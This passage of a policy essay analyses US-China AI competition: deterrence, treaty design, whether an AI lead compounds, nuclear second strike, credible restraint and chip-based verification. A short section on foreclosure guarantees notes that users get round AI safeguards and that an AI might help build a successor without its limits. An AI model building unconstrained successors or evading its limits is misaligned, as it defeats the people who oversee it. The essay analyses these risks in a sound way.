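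Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for these dangers and think MAIM would reduce them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that racing increases the risk of escalation. But they expect a standoff like MAIM to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making AI easier to develop.

The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals disable it, so it may as well try. Suppose a government values success at 100 and expects an 80 per cent chance that its rivals will stop it. If failure brings no further loss, trying is worth 20 on average and giving up is worth nothing. The threat deters only if failure brings a further loss of more than 25.

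Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the government would have to spend heavily on protecting the project and would face increasing pressure from its rivals. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the problem of escalation worse, because a threat severe enough to deter a determined government is also more dangerous to carry out, and the government may doubt that its rival would dare.

If deterrence did work, it would prevent either power from eliminating the other as a governance centre. Smaller states would benefit, but they would have no say in the standoff.

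### Whether two states may rule the rest

The draft treaty would give smaller states obligations but little influence. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, and France would have no vote on the limits they enforced. The two powers could amend the treaty without any other member's approval. States that had not joined would face the same prohibition, although a treaty cannot normally bind a state that has not accepted it. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and it is hard to count training a model as one.

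Scher and colleagues argue that the Council would reflect the power the two countries already have over frontier AI, and that a small body can act quickly. It could later admit other states with influence over AI development, possibly including the Netherlands because of ASML. All members could attend a review conference every three years and file complaints, including about the misuse of force. Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of superintelligence.

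The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an unequal agreement can attract members. It has 191 parties, though it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. The draft AI agreement is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same limits on training as everyone else.

These answers explain why both powers would need a veto, but not why the others should have no vote. Negotiators could keep the two vetoes and still require a majority of the other members to approve amendments. Scher and colleagues compare their Council with the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members from every region. A broader council would act more slowly but be easier to reconcile with the equal rights that China says all states have.

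### Where practice stands in December 2026

The London institute Chatham House judged in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) that binding coordination on many aspects of AI governance was "close to impossible". It said that the United States had no incentive to limit its companies through international agreements when it could regulate them at home, and that China could not accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. China's objection applies directly to the draft treaty, which would require developers to show inspectors their training code and data.

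Chatham House still thought limited cooperation was possible in narrow areas, and that a crisis could make much more possible, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety. Barnett's analysis suggests that waiting for a crisis is dangerous, because it might involve a model that governments could no longer contain. A more hopeful precedent is the START treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite their deep distrust of each other.

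American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections. After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen two years later, the two countries still had no agreement to limit AI training or to let either inspect the other's data centres.

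The United States and China may not be in an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips. They fear that talk of a race could start one. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, and it would require far less trust than the draft treaty.

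Others have tried to act without the two powers. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic still matter because they bring two leading American developers into an arrangement that their own government has not joined. But the companies can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate, and the Call gives neither Washington nor Beijing any assurance about the other.

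Two weeks later António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A UN framework would give other states a voice, which the draft treaty does not. It could restrain frontier AI only if the United States and China let outsiders examine their most advanced projects, and neither has agreed to do so. The next session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027, falls halfway through the one-year period Guterres proposed.

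## Whether a lead in AI can become permanent dominance

The United States and China will be slow to accept outside limits if either expects to gain a permanent lead. If leads fade, a country that has fallen behind can keep its own rules while it catches up, and the leader has reason to treat it well because the two will bargain again. But if a lead keeps growing, the leader will eventually no longer need other countries, and the EU's AI Act, WAICO and the UN panel would survive only with its permission.

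Researchers call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), following a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, defines this as the ability of one actor to secure its preferred outcomes by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A large but temporary lead does not qualify. In 1945, for example, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union tested one four years later. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lesser position, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation.

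A country that leads in AI might become permanently dominant because AI speeds up its research, economic growth or weapons development. Control of chips could then keep rivals from catching up.

### When AI does the research

The process would start inside a company, where better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid version of this process "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

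The leading companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

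Research speeds up disproportionately as AI does more of the work. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50 per cent it would go twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when hardly anything still has to wait for a person or a slow experiment. Anthropic's figure rose very quickly in six months, but it does not yet imply runaway progress.

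These figures also provide little evidence about states. Anthropic and OpenAI compete within one country, and their reports cover no Chinese laboratory. Both companies sell models that researchers elsewhere can use for the same purpose. The American government does not automatically control what the companies discover. However, Patell and Guest point out that the government could buy the results, and that Chinese military researchers already treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

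Nor does feedback necessarily make a lead longer. If two countries follow the same accelerating path and one is seven months behind, it reaches every stage seven months late, however steep the path becomes. But the same seven months produce a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The leader is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every month. Once progress slows, the rival closes the gap within seven months. To make its dominance permanent, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to gain something its rival could not copy later, or to stop the rival from advancing.

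### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Economic growth could turn a temporary technical lead into a large material one. If two economies start at the same size and grow at constant rates *g* and *h*, the ratio between them after *t* years is ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*))^*t*. The table shows how long this ratio takes to reach various values.

| Annual growth rates | Twice as large | Ten times as large | 99 per cent of combined output |
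|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 8 years | 26 years | 53 years |
| 30% and 5% | 3.2 years | 11 years | 22 years |

Twice the output would be a serious advantage, but it would not give complete control. The difference in growth would also have to last, and in recent history large differences in growth have mostly favoured countries that were catching up. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had already developed.

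Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a more extreme possibility, which he calls speculative. Economies now need workers and cannot quickly produce more of them. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, an economy could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, and a country with a head start would grow faster than its rivals even if they all had the same technology.

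Davidson's simplest model makes each economy's growth rate proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and grows at 6 per cent a year, while another starts at 40 and grows at 4 per cent, with both rates rising continuously as the economies grow. After ten years they reach 150 and 67. After fifteen they reach 600 and 100, and a year later 1,500 and 111. The larger economy's share of the total rises from 60 to 93 per cent, even though the smaller one keeps growing. The formula gives infinite output within seventeen years, so physical limits would have to stop the process.

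Davidson tests this argument against several objections:

- **Trade.** Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else.
- **Self-sufficiency.** No country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that cutting off trade might reduce output to a third for a while. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months.
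- **Precedent.** Members of a bloc might fear that some of them would later outgrow the others in the same way. A shared ideology could reassure them, and a single country would not face this problem.
- **Copying.** Other countries can imitate inventions for much less than it costs to make them. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection.

The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output eightfold. Davidson suggests that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. The American share can't rise eightfold, because it is already about a quarter. But if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would reach about 73 per cent, which roughly matches Davidson's estimate. The British precedent is also evidence against permanent dominance, because other countries adopted Britain's methods and the United States overtook it before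 1900.

Davidson expects American AI to spread because American companies would have plenty of machine intelligence, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. The companies would profit by having their systems instruct workers in German factories, for example, and the robots those workers built would be in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many such sales. Davidson thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies might do so to hold back authoritarian countries, by extending today's chip controls. A small group that had seized power might also try.

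In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did the research, because a company would have few human employees for spies to recruit. This is plausible for software, but buyers could still take apart robots and chips, and better secrecy would not give the leader factories abroad. If building up industry took many years after software progress had slowed, other countries would still have time to catch up.

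A country might be able to make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay richer than the others even after they had learned everything it knew. Nobody yet has the technology this would require, and Davidson does not know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of these resources.

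### Why chips matter more than models

Copying a model does not give a rival the computers to run it. According to Segal's figures, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in May 2025. If both countries had the same model and AI did most of their research, the United States could run about five times as many artificial researchers. Two countries whose best models are almost equally good can therefore differ greatly in what they can do with them.

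Chips are also easier to withhold than ideas, but the United States cannot withhold them alone, because it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The allies that help enforce chip controls therefore have some control over any lead that depends on them, at least until the United States no longer needs their help. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and make do with fewer chips. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's findings that American laboratories rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese firms use less computing power and may give up some performance as a result.

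### How far behind China is

Analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models either in months or as a difference in test scores. To get a figure in months, they count the time between the release of a Chinese model and that of the earliest American model that performed as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The leading open-weight models it tested were Chinese.

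Two news articles, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), both report a gap of about 3 per cent between the US and China.

| Reported in | What it compares | Gap | Earlier gap or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average | Between 4 and 14 months |
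| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months | Not applicable |
| Clark | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 |
| The Next Web | Best American and Chinese models, Stanford's 2026 index | 2.7% | 17.5 to 31.6 points in May 2023 |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | American and Chinese models, June 2026 | 6% | 9% in May; 10 to 15% on average over the year before |
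| China Daily | Top American and Chinese models, October 2026 | About 3% | Not given |

The gap is narrowing, but the percentages exaggerate how close the countries are. A model that scores 3 per cent lower may still be many months behind, especially if the test is so easy that all the best models score well. The percentages also come from different tests, so the fall from 6 per cent in June to 3 per cent in October may not mean that China halved the gap.

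Measuring a lead in months can also mislead, because when the frontier speeds up, a follower can get closer in time while the gap in ability stays the same or even grows. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It also found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, a pace at which 8 points would take about seven months. The figures are consistent if the frontier has recently advanced faster, at about 24 points a year.

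The size of the lead also depends on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was far behind on cyberattacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. CAISI based the model's cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation made comparisons only with publicly released American models, so any stronger unreleased American models would make the real gap larger.

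Capability spreads partly because leading companies sell access to their models. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. Moonshot also planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which any government with enough hardware could run. AI specialists also carry knowledge between countries, and The Next Web reports that their migration to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent.

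So the measured gap shows only how well China keeps up while American companies sell their models to the world. If Moonshot depends heavily on those models, keeping them secret could lengthen the American lead considerably, but the companies would lose most of their revenue.

The two countries may also want different things from AI. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were trying to spread AI through manufacturing, medicine and government, not to build human-level general AI. He still put Chinese models several months or more behind. China installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, according to the same Stanford index. If growth depends more on factories than on the best model, the country that leads in AI research might not grow the fastest.

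### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A country far ahead in AI and industry would still face rivals that could destroy its cities. Nuclear deterrence relies on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not remove this capability. North Korea has a tiny economy and 2 per cent of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by anyone.

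RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd warned that advanced AI might suddenly produce "wonder weapons" or shift the global balance of power. Fearon thinks neither is likely enough to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won wars between great powers. Now conflicts between them are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

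In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and former White House official Nikita Lalwani described three ways to defeat a nuclear second strike. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop the surviving missiles. They think each would be very difficult. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, and it hides in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar.

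The attacker has almost no margin for error. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95 per cent chance against each launcher. It also could not rehearse the attack on the real targets.

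Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly undermine nuclear deterrence through cyberattacks on command systems. The American lead over Kimi K3 also looked unusually large in cyber capabilities. But each side can use AI to defend its networks, and some countries have prepared for losing their command systems. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

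Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that cost, not physics, has protected nuclear forces. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. AI might cut the leader's military costs by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s. The leader could then fill space with interceptors and with radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, and send underwater drones to follow the submarines. A rival could build more missiles, but each would cost the rival more than the leader spent to counter it.

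The numbers support only part of this argument. At the two space companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up 49 to 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, the remaining costs, including materials and manual work, would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks many components could become much cheaper. But a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In Pimpale's example of a reversed ratio, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold cut. Equal prices might still be enough for a country whose economy was already twice the size of its rival's.

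Fearon expects threatened states to respond with decoys, weapons hidden abroad or at sea, and missiles that change course unpredictably. These responses take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore think the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the Cold War because the Soviet navy was slow to make them quieter, but it never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

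Experts also disagree about how complete an attack would have to be. Many academics think victory would be meaningless if even 10 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons got through. American policy has long aimed to limit damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who held that view might take a risk that deterrence theorists consider irrational. Coates nevertheless concludes, according to Patell and Guest, that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to give a state a decisive strategic advantage, because so many technical conditions would have to be met at once.

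Even if nuclear deterrence holds, it only partly protects a plural order. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and in the EU only France has them. Allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons are in a weak position if that country is the one dominating them. Nuclear threats are also credible only when a government's survival or territory is at stake, and no state would risk nuclear war to keep its own AI testing rules. A dominant AI power could leave China and Russia intact while other countries adopted its standards because they had no practical alternative.

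### What evidence would settle the question

A growing gap as AI takes over more research would be the clearest sign that leads compound. The longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months. If American laboratories automated most of their work and the lag then grew well beyond that, the case for permanent dominance would be much stronger. A steady lag of four to eight months would suggest that leads fade, provided that the difference in ability on any given date was not also widening. So far the evidence on models suggests that they do fade, but it comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

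A second test would come if American companies withheld their best models for a year or more. If Chinese developers kept pace without being able to query those models, that would show they did not depend on copying them. If they fell behind, that would show today's gap was small because the United States had allowed them access.

Growth rates would be the best evidence on whether a lead in AI can become permanent dominance through economic power. No large economy has yet grown by 20 per cent a year because of AI. If one did, the location of the new factories and robots would matter, because a boom spread over many countries would strengthen several governance centres at once.

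The military evidence will be the hardest to obtain. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, and would probably have time to respond. But they might not notice that an AI system had become much better at finding submarines in data the leader already collected. Governments would have to guess whether the advantage was real, and a rival that feared the worst might act before anyone knew. Its decision would depend heavily on whether it believed a promise by the leader not to use the advantage.

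## Whether the strongest state can bind itself

A government that is about to become much more powerful may sincerely promise not to abuse its strength, but its rivals will still ask why it would keep the promise once nobody could punish it for breaking it. A promise is a credible commitment if others believe it because its maker will later still have reason to keep it or be unable to break it. If the leading AI power can make such a commitment, other governance centres are more likely to survive its lead, and its rivals have less reason to attack before it pulls ahead.

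### Why rivals may act first

War destroys things that both sides value, so some deal would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may bluff about their strength or their willingness to fight. But even two governments that know everything about each other may go to war if one cannot trust the other to keep the deal.

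Suppose two states dispute an income of 1 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the income for ever. Fighting is then worth 0.4 a year to each, so both prefer an equal split. But next year one state's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 0.64 a year to that state, so it will demand at least that much and leave its rival with no more than 0.36. The rival does better by fighting now, which is worth 0.4 a year to it. If it cares enough about later years, it will fight even if offered all of the first year's income. Both states would prefer a permanent equal split to war, but the rising state cannot credibly promise one, because it will soon be able to get more.

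*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general result that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the states save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake and both states are patient, the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d* / (1 − *d*).

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that makes war worthwhile |
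|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so by this rule no shift in power would justify starting one. Sabotage would destroy much less. If a cyberattack could halt an AI project with little loss, even a small expected shift in power might justify the attack. The rule therefore suggests that a rival would try sabotage before open war, despite the risk of escalation.

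In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders took great risks in 1914 partly because Russian power was growing. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised not to, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Similarly, China might act against an American AI project, even without expecting an invasion, if it thought it would otherwise lose its say over trade, technology and its own AI rules.

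Fearon also suggests that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this removes its rival's reason to attack. European states that had won territory sometimes did this by letting others make compensating gains. The AI equivalent would be to share models or computing power.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause a preventive war are exceedingly rare. The worry is that AI might produce one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. The pace of progress matters greatly. In one model that Powell examines, states never fight if each concession changes their relative strength only slightly, but a sudden jump, such as from gaining control of a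 mountain pass, can lead to war.

### Leaders that tied themselves to institutions

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that some dominant states had partly solved this problem. The book examines how newly powerful states rebuilt the international order after 1815, 1919, 1945 and the end of the Cold War.

The winner of a major war is at the height of its power and can expect its advantage to shrink, so it can offer weaker states a bargain. It accepts limits on how it uses its power and gives them a voice in joint decisions. In return, they accept rules that suit the winner and may outlast its dominance. The weaker states gain some protection against domination and abandonment. Institutions make the bargain last because shared procedures, staff and military planning become hard to leave. Ikenberry thought democracies were better at making such promises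 because their politics are more open, which lets foreign governments see decisions coming and try to influence them.

In his 1998 article *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry used this binding effect to explain why American alliances had not faded after the Soviet threat disappeared.

Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* called Ikenberry's *After Victory* a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization really bind a leading state. A state strong enough to frighten its partners is usually strong enough to ignore an institution too. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation and against the wishes of France and Germany, two of its NATO allies. The institutions did not stop the invasion, although acting without them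 made it harder for the United States to find partners. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) returned to the argument in light of that war and the rise of China.

*Summer Reading*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of Ikenberry's later book *Liberal Leviathan*, argues that the bargain is most likely when the leader is highly dominant and can credibly promise restraint, and when other states are willing to be locked in. It doubts that these conditions still held, because the United States was in relative decline and had lost credibility, and rising powers had little reason to accept a Western-dominated order.

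AI could restore American dominance but remove the motive for the bargain, because a leader has little need for rules that outlast its advantage unless it expects that advantage to fade. The evidence on models so far suggests that AI leads do fade. If so, the United States would be wise to make such a bargain while it still has most of the world's AI computing power. Pax Silica is not such a bargain, because its members have no procedure for appealing if Washington cuts off their supply.

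### Four ways to signal restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals before it had a decisive strategic advantage. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI made this easy. This promise is narrow because a country could keep its territory and government but still lose its freedom to choose AI rules if the leading state threatened its trade or chip supply.

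Even this narrow promise may not hold if power or intentions shift. A penalty that looks huge today might seem trivial to a state whose economy AI had made many times larger. Intentions can change because the same leaders want more once they can get it, or because new leaders take office, and one president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next will do.

Governments usually make a promise or threat more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest use a standard division into four kinds of costly signal. Most of the general examples in the table involve threats, because scholars have studied threats more than reassurance.

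| Signal | When the state pays | General example | Possible use for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would embarrass leaders who broke it | A vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Paying for research on making AI systems follow rules about sovereignty |
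| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | Continuing to pay for that research |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which repay some of their cost if the state carries out its threat to fight | Placing valuable assets with a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint here, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive attack. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and would lose 30 in a preventive war. If it accepts a sunk cost of 20 to look harmless, it still ends up with 80. It would prefer war to pretending only if the sunk cost exceeded 130. A restrained government gains nothing from dominance, so it would accept a sunk cost of at most 30 to avoid the same war. No sunk cost can therefore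 distinguish the two.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better. At 100 or more, it would remove the aggressive government's reason to seize dominance, and a government that kept its word would lose nothing. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states would have little power to punish a country that had already become dominant.

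Patell and Guest therefore consider escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. The United States might, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked another state. Washington could try to recover them by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. The arrangement would give the host considerable leverage, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like it today.

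They also suggest steps Washington could start taking now. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. The last step would be a real change, because the Trump administration held that it needed no congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. None of these steps would be enough alone, and some could backfire. A new policy on AI-designed weapons, for instance, might lead rivals to think such weapons were close.

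### Removing the option of attack

A state could go further and make an attack impossible, or at least very difficult. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It might ensure that American AI systems lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that they refuse to use those abilities even when the government orders them to.

Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse harmful requests reliably, and users often find ways round the safeguards. Even if they could, four further problems would remain:

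- Rivals would have to check every powerful system they knew about and also rule out secret ones.
- An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.
- The system might help to build a successor without the same limits.
- If developers made the limits impossible to remove, they could not correct mistakes in them.

A state could also build limits into its weapons. An "active shield", for example, can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it and that the United States had few weapons without such limits. The weapon would also have to identify an attack correctly, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. A simpler rule, such as one that disables a missile if it enters another country's airspace, would be harder to fool because it would depend only on the missile's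 own position.

A related idea is an automatic punishment, such as cutting power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, if a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a mechanism that shuts down a country's defences needs far better evidence than one that restores sanctions, because a false alarm could leave the country open to attack.

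### The hardest case and the uncertain one

In the hardest case, rivals are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would then be difficult, but might be possible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think the prospects are much better in the more realistic case where rivals are unsure. Rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would gain it or use it to threaten their survival. They may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise of restraint only has to hold until they catch up.

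Some invented figures show why uncertainty helps. Suppose a rival thinks domination would be ten times as bad as a preventive war. It should wait as long as it puts the risk of domination below 10 per cent. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and sees an even chance that the United States will use that advantage to dominate, the risk is 50 per cent. Measures that halved this risk would still leave it at 25 per cent, too high for the rival to wait.

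Suppose the rival sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it. The overall risk falls to 15 per cent. The same measures would halve it to 7.5 per cent, so they would prevent a war in this uncertain case but not in the hardest one.

This reassurance is also fragile. If a technical breakthrough convinced the rival that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was sure to get it, the risk on these figures would immediately rise to 25 per cent, even though American intentions had not changed. So the best time to build up credible promises is while the outcome is still in doubt.

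### How chips could help to verify a promise

Verification can make a state's promise more credible because the state can no longer cheat in secret. Without it, each country must rely on the other's word or on its own spies, as with the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. But an inspector who sees enough of an AI project to check a claim may also learn how to copy the technology.

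*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical solution in which a sealed case would hold each AI chip, or a small group of chips, together with a second processor that records what the chips do. That processor could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the data, the code or even the exact amount of computing. If someone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret key that makes its reports trustworthy, and it could also disable the chips.

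Rivals would have to trust the devices too. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that the two sides could design them together, or that each could build one of two processors that must agree. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If there were 1,000 fakes and inspectors tested a random 0.1 per cent of all devices, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one fake.

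These devices do not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust, and building them may take several years. They could not control older chips, and governments would still need spies to look for secret data centres. It would also be hard to tell from the devices what a calculation is for, such as whether a chip in a drone is being used to deliver parcels or bombs.

Better verification would not settle what the leader should promise. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader promises not to threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, but may keep getting richer and more advanced. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leader also gives up part of its lead by limiting its computing power, sharing its models or letting others veto large training runs.

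Leaders will prefer the sovereignty guarantee because it requires them to give up less. Followers have good reason to want the other, because they may be too weak to demand a new guarantee if the leader later invents a threatening technology that the first does not cover. Followers therefore gain more by bargaining early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

Verification also has to work quickly. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if states detect and punish cheating well enough, but judges AI less favourable for this than past arms control successes on most of eight points of comparison. This is one author's assessment, but it fits a warning from Fearon. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but expecting to meet again will not protect them if either can kill the other with one surprise shot,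 because the victim would not survive to retaliate.

### A model of when an agreement holds

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement on safe AI development. If both keep it, each gets 1. If one secretly breaks it, the other soon finds out, and an unrestricted race begins. The result depends on three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race. A value of 1.5 means that victory is worth half as much again as keeping the agreement.
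- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement, provided that no catastrophe happens.

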